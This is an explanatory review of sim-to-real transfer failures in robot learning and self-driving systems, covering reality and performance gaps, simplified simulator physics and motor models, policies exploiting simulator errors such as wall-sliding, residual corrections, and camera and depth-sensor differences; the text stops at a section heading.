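# Sim-to-real transfer failures in robotics and autonomous driving, and what they show about brittle learned policies

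## How robots learn from simulation or recorded data, and what counts as a transfer failure

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's controller in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. Engineers use it for legged robots, drones and robot arms, and developers of self-driving cars use simulators for part of their training. The method has produced four-legged robots that cross rough ground and, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues recount in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2026), drones that beat human champions in races. But it also fails regularly, and a controller that succeeds almost every time in the simulator may drop an object, fall over or stall on hardware. Controllers trained on recordings of the real world fail in a related way when the machine meets something the recordings left out.

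Developers try to transfer a policy, which is the function, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. A robot arm's policy might take in two camera images and output a small hand movement, twenty times a second. A car's policy might take in several seconds of camera footage and output a path. Developers usually freeze the network once training ends, a practice that *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls "train-then-fix". Any errors in the policy then remain until somebody retrains it.

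### Two ways to train a policy

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In a simulator, the program puts a virtual robot in a starting position, the policy outputs an action, and the simulator computes where everything ends up a fraction of a second later. A scoring rule written by the engineers then returns a reward, such as a positive number for forward speed or a large negative one for falling. After many attempts, an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and the process repeats. Often thousands of simulated copies run at once.

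A robot running an untrained policy falls constantly, which does no damage in simulation but would wreck a real machine. *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of lecture slides by the roboticist Guanya Shi, lists safety, low cost and the absence of wear among the reasons to use simulation. It also notes that a simulator supplies exact values that a real robot can only estimate, such as the force under each foot.

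Speed may be the main advantage of simulation over real-world recording. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on robot learning from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that the developers of GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, generated 780,000 simulated trajectories (recorded attempts at a task) in 11 hours. It also reports that 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to gather 76,000 trajectories for DROID, a dataset of real robot recordings. In driving, simulation is attractive because it can produce rare events. *The Waymo World Model* (2026), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a learned simulator that can stage a tornado or an encounter with an elephant, which no test fleet could record on demand.

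In imitation learning, a person drives the car or steers the robot arm by remote control while the machine records its sensor readings and the person's actions. Training then adjusts the network to output the recorded action for each recorded observation, without needing a simulator or a reward. The simplest form is called behaviour cloning. Many current robot-arm policies are trained by imitation, including most vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The weakness of imitation learning is that demonstrators encounter only some situations, and rarely those that follow a mistake.

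Developers often combine simulation and recorded data. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a common recipe for driving, in which a policy first learns to handle ordinary traffic by imitating human drivers, then trains by reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous cases, many of them simulated. Combining the two sources also makes the label "zero-shot" less clear. The label means that a policy trained in simulation gets no further training on the physical machine, but as *Physical AI* points out, the developers may still have used real data to set the simulator's parameters, to rebuild real scenes in it, or to choose which version of the policy to keep.

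### The reality gap and the performance gap

The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, in physics, sensing or actuation. Aljalbout and colleagues write its two main parts as averages:

G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

Here, s is a state, meaning the full physical situation of the robot and its surroundings, and a is an action. T gives the probabilities of every possible next state after that action, either in the simulator (T_sim) or in reality (T_real). O does the same for the sensor readings that a state produces. D is any measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and E is the average over situations that occur in the real world. G_dyn, the dynamics gap, therefore measures how differently the simulator and reality behave given the same state and action. G_perc, the perception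 gap, measures how much their sensor readings differ.

The performance gap belongs to one particular policy:

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

Here π is the policy, and J is its expected return, meaning the total reward per attempt, averaged over many attempts. In the full formula, a discount factor γ (at least 0 and less than 1) makes later rewards count for less. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference matters.

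Suppose a robot arm has to put a mug on a shelf, with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure, and no discounting. The policy succeeds in 95 of 100 simulated trials and 60 of 100 real ones. J_sim is then 0.95, J_real is 0.60, and the performance gap is 0.35, or 35 percentage points. With samples of this size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 25 to 45 points. Physical trials are slow, so experimenters often run far fewer than 100. Six successes in ten real attempts would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent.

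The performance gap also means little unless it is reported with the real success rate, because a policy that fails every time in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero. Even the success rate doesn't distinguish an arm that stops short of the shelf from one that smashes the mug.

A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap. For example, a walking policy that uses only joint angles and balance sensors will not be affected if the simulator shows every floor in the wrong colour. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact simulator is neither achievable nor necessary, since transfer can succeed whenever the policy tolerates the differences. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics or appearance during training, is meant to produce that tolerance. Aljalbout and colleagues also cite work in which a model that was accurate mainly in the situations that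 arise under good behaviour gave better control than a model that was equally accurate everywhere.

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows, entirely in simulation, that an error lowers success when it affects something the policy depends on. Adding noise to the hand position that the software reports to eight vision-language-action models barely changed their success rate, which was 93.1 percent with the noise and 93.2 percent without it. The models apparently located the arm by camera. When the team instead added noise to the arm controller's own position estimate, the arm actually moved wrongly, and one model's success rate fell from 96 percent to 47 percent at an error of 2 centimetres.

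Aljalbout and colleagues sort the sources of the gap into four groups.

| Source | Example of a difference | Possible result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | A real battery's voltage sags under load; few simulators model the battery | Motors deliver less torque than the movement needs |
| Perception | Simulated depth errors are purely random; real ones vary with distance and surface | The policy fails on error patterns absent from training |
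| Actuation | Simulated motors respond at once; real motors lag | Jerky, delayed or unstable movement, above all at speed |
| System design | Simulated messages arrive instantly; real ones arrive late or get lost | The robot freezes or slows in ways the policy never practised |

Within any of these groups, Shi distinguishes wrong parameter values from missing mechanisms. Engineers can correct a wrong value, such as a robot's mass, through system identification, which means measuring the real machine to set the simulator's parameters. If the simulator has no model of air turbulence, adjusting its parameters cannot add one.

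*Physical AI* adds a mismatch outside the physics: the simulator's definition of success may be wrong. For example, a simulator may count a peg insertion as successful because the peg reaches the right depth in the hole, even though the joint would not hold in a real fixture.

The monograph also works through an invented case of tracing a failure to its cause. Robots that open drawers in office kitchens begin to stall at one site, although the logs show that they approach and grip the drawers correctly. Engineers rebuild the kitchen in simulation, where the robot approaches in the same way and the drawer opens easily, so they suspect the drawer model. They measure the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper and find a soft-close damper and a catch that the model lacked. They can diagnose the problem because they can repeat the failure, record the forces and compare the simulation with the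 real kitchen step by step.

### Distribution shift and brittleness

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters in use. The reality gap is one cause. A policy trained only on simulated floors with a single level of friction encounters a shift on the first wet tile. A narrow dataset can also cause a shift, even when no simulator is involved. If every recorded drive took place in dry weather, the policy has no examples of driving in snow to copy, even though all its data is real. Shifts can also develop later. Behdin and colleagues list wear among the causes, since a robot's joints loosen over months while its policy stays fixed. A policy's own small errors can also carry it into unfamiliar situations.

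A policy is brittle when its performance drops sharply under a change that is small or ordinary in its real surroundings. The definition is limited to such changes because almost any controller fails if the change is drastic enough.

Cui and colleagues tested models that control robot arms on the tasks of LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, and changed only the robot's hardware and setup. They varied camera position, calibration, control rate, wear on the gripper pads and seven other properties, each at five levels of severity. Each model made 500 attempts at every combination of task set, property and level. Across the eight models tested on all the task sets, success fell from 93.2 percent with the original setup to 91.4 percent at the mildest level, then to 84.5, 76.7, 59.1 and 50.9 percent as severity increased. The last figure is weak evidence of brittleness because the top level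 includes moving the camera by 50 degrees of arc, more than an accidental bump would. The losses at milder levels are stronger evidence, and by the second level the models had already lost about nine percent of their original success rate.

The averages hide large differences between models. When the camera and arm were miscalibrated, the success rate of one model, X-VLA, fell only from its usual 97.6 percent to 96.8 percent, averaged over all five levels. Moving the scene camera cut it to 29.5 percent. A policy can thus be robust to one kind of change and brittle under another. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), an earlier benchmark on the same tasks, likewise found changes in camera viewpoint to be among the most damaging, along with changes in the robot's starting position.

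### Which parts of a self-driving car are learned

A robot arm in a laboratory often runs on one network. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a car without a human driver, within set limits of place and conditions. The classical ADS design instead divides the software into stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

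Any stage can mix machine learning with conventional code, but path planning in such modular systems has relied mostly on hand-written rules, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026). Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that developers grew dissatisfied because traffic situations vary without practical limit, and engineers can spend years adding rules for rare ones. Dividing the system into stages also causes problems. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that developers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that a planner may work from delayed or simplified information. When a car with a modular system brakes too late, the fault could lie in a network that missed a pedestrian, in a forecast that the pedestrian would stop, or in a rule about when to yield.

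The industry has since moved toward end-to-end learning, in which training optimises the whole chain for the final driving decision. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single neural network. Waymo kept separate components, which *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes as a network that fuses sensor data quickly, a slower vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder that uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. Waymo trains this system partly on real driving and partly by reinforcement learning in simulation. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system,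 and that a system trained this way can still have modules.

Hand-set limits also remain. A separate layer in Waymo's cars checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that layer "AI-based" too. Neither post specifies which checks use written rules and which use learned models. An outsider who sees a Waymo car make a mistake therefore cannot tell from these descriptions whether a learned policy erred or a written check failed to catch the error.

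### What the evidence can establish about cause

Controlled experiments give the strongest evidence because the experimenter changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and repeats the trial until chance is an unlikely explanation. But each experiment covers only a narrow range of conditions. Cui and colleagues tested one type of simulated arm and altered one property at a time, so their results do not cover a real workshop where the camera has slipped and the gripper pads have worn down at the same time.

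Crashes on public roads are studied one at a time. In the United States, the most thorough accounts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (2022), a federal agency whose rules describe its investigations as fact-finding and which does not set out to assign blame or legal liability. It can subpoena records and witnesses, take possession of wreckage and control testing of the evidence, and it ends by naming one or more "probable causes". Companies whose products were involved may join as parties and supply technical staff, which gives investigators access to people who understand the software but often work for the firm that built it. A probable cause is a reasoned judgement about a single event. An investigation can establish what the car registered and did, second by second, but rarely what a differently trained policy would have done.

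Recall filings give less detail. *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015), the recall rules of the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, requires the manufacturer to write the report itself and submit it within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety. Some details may follow later. The report must describe the defect, the risk it creates, the events that led to the decision and the planned remedy, but it need not include a root-cause analysis. Manufacturers must also give the defect's physical location where that applies, which is easier for a cracked axle than for a behaviour spread across millions of network weights. A filing is good evidence that a company knew of an unsafe behaviour by a certain date and undertook to fix it, but it may never show whether the behaviour came from a learned model or hand-written code.

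## Wrong physics in the simulator, and policies that exploit it

A physics simulator calculates a robot's motion in small time steps. At each step it adds up the forces on every part of the robot, computes how the parts accelerate, and moves them accordingly. Developers want to simulate thousands of robots at once, so they replace slow computations with faster approximations. Many of these are harmless, but others lead to policies that rely on forces or reactions the real machine cannot produce, and a few let a policy score highly by doing something physically impossible.

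### What simulators simplify

When a rubber gripper pad closes on a mug, the rubber flattens, and the surfaces may stick, slip and stick again within a fraction of a second. Most simulators leave this out. Aljalbout and colleagues list common substitutes, such as rigid bodies that touch at single points, or springs and dampers that push overlapping bodies apart. Simulators simplify friction too. In the textbook model, a surface resists sideways force equally in every direction, up to a fixed fraction of the force pressing on it. On a graph, that limit forms a cone, which many simulators replace with a flat-sided pyramid because it is faster to compute with. A four-sided pyramid makes the grip up to 41 percent stronger along the diagonals than along the axes. A policy trained with such contacts may squeeze a real mug too lightly, so that it slips.

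Simulated motors are usually too good. In most simulators a motor delivers the requested torque (turning force) at once and in full. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, used a more faithful model for Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight electric motors:

τ = K · I

I = (V − K · ω) / R

Here τ is the torque, I the current, V the applied voltage, ω the speed of rotation, R the electrical resistance and K a constant of the motor. A spinning motor generates a voltage, K · ω, that opposes the supply, so less torque is available at higher speeds. Even this model overestimated the real robot's torque, which levelled off as the current rose. Minitaur often sank down or failed to lift its feet under a controller that worked in simulation.

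The same equations show that a motor's maximum torque falls with the battery's voltage. Tan and colleagues allowed for a supply of between 14.0 and 16.8 volts, depending on charge. At standstill, a motor loses 17 percent of its maximum torque when the supply drops from 16.8 to 14.0 volts. If it is spinning fast enough to generate 8 volts of its own, it loses 32 percent, because only 6.0 volts remain to drive the current instead of 8.8. The loss is therefore worst during fast movements, which also drain the battery fastest. A policy trained with a constant supply may attempt a jump that the real robot no longer has the power to make.

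Simulators can also get delay wrong. On Minitaur, Tan and colleagues measured a delay between command and reported movement of 3 milliseconds for the small controller that runs the motors, and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer that runs the policy. Their original simulator set both delays to zero. If the robot's body is tipping at 57 degrees per second, a reading that is 19 milliseconds old is wrong by about one degree. The policy then corrects for a tilt that has already changed, overshoots, and corrects again in the other direction. Strong corrections are stable when feedback is instant, so training does not discourage them, but on the robot they can turn into growing oscillations. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that manufacturers' motor software often adds filters and rate limits that outsiders cannot inspect. General-purpose simulators leave these out too.

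### How small errors add up

A simulator that is slightly wrong at every step can be very wrong after a hundred steps. The simulation lemma, a standard result in the theory of reinforcement learning, limits how far a policy's simulated and real scores can drift apart. It covers the case where simulator and reality have the same rewards and differ only in what happens after each action. For each state and action, take the probability of every possible next state in the simulator and in reality, and add up the absolute differences. This sum is the L1 distance, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for predictions with nothing in common. If it never exceeds ε, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

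| J_sim(π) − J_real(π) | ≤ γ ε / (2 (1 − γ)²)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a policy that earns the full reward of 1 at every step scores 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. An error ε of 0.01 allows a difference of 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5, about half the maximum.

An L1 distance of 0.01 means that 0.005 of the probability is on the wrong next states, because the distance counts each misplaced portion twice, once where it is missing and once where it turns up. Landing in a wrong state can lose at most all future reward, which is 100, so the expected loss from each step is at most 0.005 × 100 = 0.5. Discounting makes later steps count for less, and the weights 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … add up to 99. The total loss is therefore at most 0.5 × 99 = 49.5.

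This bound is a worst case, and the loss comes near it only if every error sends the robot somewhere disastrous. Suppose a simulated robot walks forever without falling, while the real one has a 0.5 percent chance of falling at each step and can never get up. The real robot's score is about 67, a loss of 33, which is still less than the bound allows. Most physical errors are milder, and a policy that senses a small displacement can often correct it.

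The bound grows quickly with the length of the task. At a discount factor of 0.9, where only the next ten steps or so matter much, the same ε allows a loss of 0.45 out of a maximum of 10, or 4.5 percent. But the lemma rarely gives a usable number for a real robot, because it ignores how close two states are to each other. If the simulator predicts with certainty that a foot will land one millimetre from where it really lands, the L1 distance is 2, the maximum possible.

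In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured how errors accumulate, using a second simulator in place of reality. They recorded a simulated humanoid's actions in one simulator and replayed them in the other. The average position error of its body parts was 19.5 millimetres after a quarter of a second, 33.3 after half a second and 80.8 after a full second. A policy with working sensors should drift less, because it can correct its errors, whereas the replayed actions were fixed.

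### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

The lemma's bound holds for every policy, including one that developers choose for its high simulated score. But choosing this way favours policies whose simulated scores are too high, and it can reject better policies whose simulated scores are too low. In the example above, a simulated score may be off by up to 49.5 points in either direction, so the policy that scores best in simulation could score up to 99 points lower in reality than the best one available.

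Suppose that 100 policies would each score 50 points on the real robot, and that the simulator scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. If the developers keep the policy with the highest simulated score, that score will average about 75, because the largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. With only 10 policies to choose from, the highest simulated score would average about 65, and with 10,000 it would average nearly 89. In all three cases, the chosen policy would still score 50 on the robot.

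Selection does help when the policies differ in true value. If their true values also varied with a standard deviation of 10, the winner of 100 would score about 85 in simulation and have a true value of about 68. The developers would still have picked a policy well above average, but the simulator would have overstated its value by about 17 points.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. In their setting, developers do not know physical quantities such as mass and friction exactly, so they draw n versions of the simulator from a range of plausible values and look for the policy with the best average score. The bias is

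E[ max_θ Ĵ_n(θ) ] − max_θ J(θ) ≥ 0

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy's network, Ĵ_n(θ) is its average score over the n sampled simulators, and J(θ) is its average over the whole range. The bias can never be negative. In any sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy, and that policy's score is correct on average. The bias shrinks as n grows. But the proof assumes that the simulators' errors average out. If every version lacks air resistance, drawing more of them does not help.

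Muratore and colleagues also tested policies on two laboratory devices. On the Ball-Balancer, a policy controls a motor-driven plate to keep a ball at its centre. On the Cart-Pole, it moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. Each policy had 40 trials on the Ball-Balancer and 10 on the Cart-Pole. Policies trained on a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained on varied simulators mostly transferred. The failures fit the theory, though they don't prove that the policies exploited specific simulator errors. In further simulated tests, policies trained on one setting also did worse when the ball's mass or the delay changed, so they may just have been too finely tuned to that setting.

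### From evolved controllers to sliding along walls

Roboticists knew of the problem long before deep learning. In the 1990s many of them used evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best-scoring controllers, make altered copies of them, and repeat. In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) used one to produce neural networks for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors. They first built a detailed simulation with parameters measured on the real machine. They then evolved networks that avoided obstacles or drove towards a light, under different levels of simulated noise, and ran them on the robot.

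The robot behaved most like the simulation when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. Evolution in a noise-free simulation can favour a network that depends on a sensor returning exactly the same value every time. Too much noise may lead to networks that ignore cues that would be reliable enough in reality. The agreement was qualitative, and the robot was slow and could not fall over, so the result left open whether the method would work for legged robots.

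Koos, Mouret and Doncieux evolved walking gaits for a four-legged robot and found that gaits that did well in simulation could fail on the real robot. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), they proposed in 2010 that the best-scoring solutions often rely on phenomena that the simulator models badly. They therefore made the search balance performance in simulation against the likelihood of transfer. In 2013 they added a function that estimates a controller's real performance from its parameters, so that not every candidate has to be tried on the robot. Their approach directs the search away from behaviours the simulator models badly, without changing the simulator itself. The drawback is that the search may pass over a gait that is fast in simulation and would have worked on the robot.

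Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that policies for steering a wheeled robot to a given point in an unfamiliar building were exploiting an error in Habitat, a widely used navigation simulator. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, a convention that makes video game characters easier to control. The real robot, a LoCoBot, stopped on contact. Habitat also measured each movement as a straight line from start to end, even if that line cut through a wall. A policy could therefore drive into a corner, slide around it, and get credit for a path shorter than any real robot could take.

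To see how much this mattered, Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory room in three layouts and rebuilt it in the simulator. They ran nine trained policies three times on each of five routes per layout, for 405 runs in the real room and 405 in simulation. Eight of the nine policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The team then searched for better simulator settings without retraining the policies. With sliding switched off, the correlation rose to 0.844. The correlation for path efficiency, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards short routes, rose from 0.603 to 0.875.

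The improvement is large, but the final figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, chose the one with the highest correlation, and reported that correlation for the same nine policies. Selecting on a noisy score in this way also inflates a policy's simulated performance. Still, a similar pattern turned up for robot arms and hands. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 with a general benchmark and 0.895 with simulations built to match the real set-up.

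The experiment gives good evidence that sliding inflated the simulated scores, but much weaker evidence that training with it made the policies worse on the real robot. Three of the nine policies had trained with sliding switched on. When Kadian and colleagues switched it off and tested in a larger set of scanned buildings, the path efficiency of these three fell by an average of 0.27, against 0.17 for the other six, so the three evidently depended on sliding more. Kadian and colleagues write that such policies "fail disastrously in the real world", yet on the real robot the three averaged 0.61 and the other six 0.55. The three had also trained without simulated motor noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding.

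### Better motor models for legged robots

Walking policies command the joints directly, so errors in the motor model affect everything they do. When Tan and colleagues first trained a policy for the Minitaur robot in an unmodified simulator, it learned only a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately. They took a robot apart to weigh and measure its parts, replaced the default motor model with one whose torque levels off, and added the measured delays. The policy then learned to gallop without an example to copy. The gallop reached 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot.

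A comparison on a second gait, trotting, shows which changes mattered. For each of three conditions, Tan and colleagues trained 100 controllers, picked the three with the highest simulated scores, and ran each one three times on the robot.

| Training condition | Simulated performance | Performance on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | Good | Poor |
| Original simulator, with random pushes | Good | Poor |
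| Improved motors and delays, with random pushes | Good | Close to simulation |

Picking three out of 100 by simulated score can introduce the bias that Muratore and colleagues describe. But the selection was equally strict in all three conditions, so it cannot explain why only the last group transferred. The random pushes were strong enough to knock the simulated robot off balance, but they could not make up for a bad motor model. Tan and colleagues found that leaving either the motor model or the delays out of training made controllers fail on the robot.

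Tan and colleagues also found that giving a policy more information could hurt its performance on the real robot. Some controllers received only four numbers, describing the body's tilt and how fast it was changing. Others also received the eight motor angles, which improved scores in simulation but lowered them on the robot. The researchers suspect that with twelve inputs, the real robot more often produces combinations of readings that never came up in training.

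Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, so they are comparatively easy to describe with equations. ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, has 12 joints with a spring between motor and leg. The springs protect the robot from impacts but make its response to a command depend on the size of the movement. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, therefore trained a neural network to simulate the motors. The network predicts a joint's torque from six numbers: the joint's speed and the difference between its commanded and actual angle, each measured now, 0.01 seconds ago and 0.02 seconds ago. The earlier readings matter because a single reading doesn't show delays or the state of the spring.

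To collect training data, the team made the robot's feet trace waves at various speeds while someone disturbed the robot by hand. The team could record all 12 joints at once, 400 times a second, so it collected more than a million samples in less than four minutes. On data held back from training, the network's average error in predicting torque was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model of an ideal motor that responds instantly, on joints that can deliver up to 40. The simulator then used the network to compute the torques and ordinary physics to compute the motion of the rigid parts.

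Hwangbo and colleagues compared their learned motor model with two alternatives. They trained one policy with ideal motors and another with a model built from equations and measured parameters, which they had tuned by hand for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step on the robot without falling. The limbs shook violently, and the team suspects that the models had some of the delays wrong. The policy trained with the learned motor model walked for five minutes without failing. A separate policy trained for speed reached 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on the robot, 25 percent above ANYmal's previous record.

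ANYmal's policies were much less sensitive to other errors. The team expected its estimates of mass and similar properties to be off by up to 20 percent, so it trained the policies on 30 versions of the robot with different values. The policies later kept working with about two kilograms of different equipment and with one joint drive whose spring was three times stiffer. The two failed alternatives were trained the same way, so varying the masses did not compensate for the wrongly simulated motors. The learned motor model's error rose from 0.74 to 0.97 newton-metres on movements from the trained walking policies, which differed from the waves it had learned from. The model also treats each joint separately, which would not suit hydraulic legs that share one pressure supply.

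### Correcting a simulator with recorded failures

Hwangbo and colleagues replaced one part of the simulator with a neural network. A residual model leaves the simulator intact and learns a correction for its errors. Some residual models adjust the simulator's output, such as the predicted position of a foot. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a network that adds missing forces to an aerodynamic model for fast drones. Other residual models adjust the input, giving the simulator a slightly different action from the one the policy chose.

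*ASAP* uses a correction to the input for the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.35 metres tall with 23 controllable joints. Gao and colleagues first trained policies in simulation to imitate athletic movements from videos of people. They ran these on the robot and recorded its motion with cameras and onboard sensors. When they replayed the recorded actions in the simulator, the simulated robot ended up somewhere else. They then used reinforcement learning to train a correction Δ that closes this difference:

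s_next = f_sim( s, a + Δ(s, a) )

Here f_sim is the original simulator, s the current state and a the action. If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, Δ learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot fails to jump in the same way the real one did. Gao and colleagues then froze Δ, trained the original policies further in the corrected simulator, and ran them on the real robot again, without Δ.

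The average position error on a kick fell 18 percent, from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres. It fell 30 percent, from 159 to 112 millimetres, on a basketball player's celebration that involves balancing on one leg, although the correction had not been trained on that movement. The hardware comparison covered only these two movements, and its only baseline was the uncorrected policy.

Gao and colleagues compared more methods by using a second simulator in place of the real world. On the hardest movements in the Genesis simulator, policies had an average error of 175 millimetres without correction and 129 with *ASAP*. Setting the original simulator's masses and motor gains to the values that best fitted the recordings did not help, and the error was 186. With a residual model that corrected the simulator's output, the error was 190, because the model overfitted its training data and its mistakes compounded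 over later steps. Fitting the parameters may have failed because the two simulators differ in ways that masses and motor gains cannot express.

The method needs recordings of a robot attempting movements it cannot yet do well, which is hard on the machine. The jumps and kicks overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke during data collection. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, so the team used 100 and corrected only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage is especially hard to model. The real-world improvements therefore come from a partial correction. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) continues the work on motor models for four-legged robots, using refined models to make them run faster.

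### When simpler physics transfers better

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Sim2Real* that navigation policies transferred better from a less exact simulator, although the experience with legs suggests that developers should make simulators as exact as they can. Their policies took in a depth image, which gives the distance to each point in view, and set a walking speed and direction once a second. In the detailed simulator, a walking controller converted these into joint torques 240 times a second, and the program computed every footfall. In the simple version, the program just moved the robot to where the set velocity would take it, unless something was in the way.

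The team ran the policies on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in an office lobby where none of the policies had trained. Each type of policy made 15 attempts. Those trained with simple physics succeeded every time. Those trained with detailed physics moved slowly and got stuck near furniture. They succeeded in 40 percent of attempts if trained in one simulator and about 67 percent if trained in the other.

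Truong and colleagues give two reasons. First, simple physics runs much faster, so the policies trained with it got about ten times as much practice in less than half the training time (500 million steps against 50 million). Second, the policies trained with detailed physics had adapted to one particular simulator. When the team moved one such policy to the other simulator, one robot's success rate fell from 49.8 percent to 22.3 percent, even though both simulators run on the same physics engine. The experiment shows which option works better for a given amount of computing time, but not how much each factor contributed, because the amount of practice and the level of detail changed together.

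The simple version worked because Spot comes with its own walking controller, which already handles balance and footing. The policy only had to choose a direction, so the details of each footfall didn't matter. Tan and Hwangbo's policies had no such controller and had to control the joints directly. Truong and colleagues say that skilled manipulation and walking itself still need high-fidelity simulation. Some realism at the right level helped even in navigation. When they measured how Spot's actual velocity differed from the commanded one and added that variation to the simple simulator, path efficiency rose from about 83 to as much as 89 percent.

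Developers of robot arms can make the same choice when a policy only has to select among existing skills. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) deliberately generated many rough simulations of situations in which a robot had failed, and used them to improve the robot's predictions of what a push or a grasp would achieve. For that purpose, the simulator must correctly predict whether an object ends up in the box, but not its exact position.

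Leaving the walking to the robot's own controller does not remove the rest of the reality gap. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) had Spot search a university floor for objects such as a fridge or a backpack. One program decided where to look next, and conventional software planned the route. The robot succeeded in 30 of 66 trials (45.5 percent), compared with a published 53.9 percent in simulation. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the real trials included smaller objects and different types of room. Several of the failures had nothing to do with walking. The depth camera was usable only up to 3 metres, compared with 5 in the simulator, and in two trials the operator had to stop the robot as it tried to walk through glass.

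## Cameras and sensors that see something different from training

When Spot tried to walk through glass, the glass was missing from its map. Depth cameras tend to measure the distance to whatever is behind a clear pane, not to the pane itself. Real sensor readings differ from simulated ones in many such ways, so a policy can fail on a robot even when the simulator models the physics correctly.

### How a rendered image differs from a photograph

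A simulator stores a room as a set of coloured surfaces. A simple renderer follows a line from an ideal pinhole through each pixel, finds the nearest surface and shades it according to a few lamps. In a real room, light bounces several times before it reaches the camera, so a red sofa tints the wall beside it and a polished floor reflects the window. Some simulators trace these bounces, but Aljalbout and colleagues note that many built for speed use simplified rendering. Simulated objects also often have generic materials and little fine texture.

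A real lens adds flare around bright lights and coloured fringes along sharp edges. The shutter also stays open for a moment, so movement smears the image. For example, a camera with 640 pixels across a 64-degree view has about ten pixels per degree. If the robot turns at 60 degrees per second and the exposure lasts a sixtieth of a second, every upright edge smears across about ten pixels. Many cheap cameras also have a rolling shutter, which records the image row by row and makes a door frame appear to lean during a turn.

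Chua and colleagues found that both blur and rolling-shutter distortion made Spot's recognition software miss things as prominent as wheelie bins when the robot searched for objects. They therefore lowered the confidence that the software's two stages needed to accept an object, from 0.5 in simulation to 0.3 and 0.35 on the robot. In 15 of the 36 failed trials, the robot identified the wrong object as its target. The lower thresholds may have contributed, but the trials did not test this separately.

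Depth cameras have errors of their own. A stereo depth camera compares two views taken a short distance apart and measures how far each point shifts between them:

Z = f · B / d

error in Z ≈ Z² · δ / (f · B)

Here Z is the distance to the point, f the focal length in pixels, B the spacing of the two lenses, d the shift in pixels and δ the error in measuring that shift. With a focal length of 600 pixels, lenses 5 centimetres apart and a matching error of a tenth of a pixel, the distance is wrong by about 3 millimetres at one metre and 5 centimetres at four metres. Many simulators instead add random noise of the same size at every distance. Real depth images also have holes along the edges of objects, where only one lens has a view of the background, and a mirror appears as a second room behind the wall. Lidar has similar problems, since its beams widen with distance and dark or slanted surfaces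 return less light.

### How a network comes to depend on the rendering

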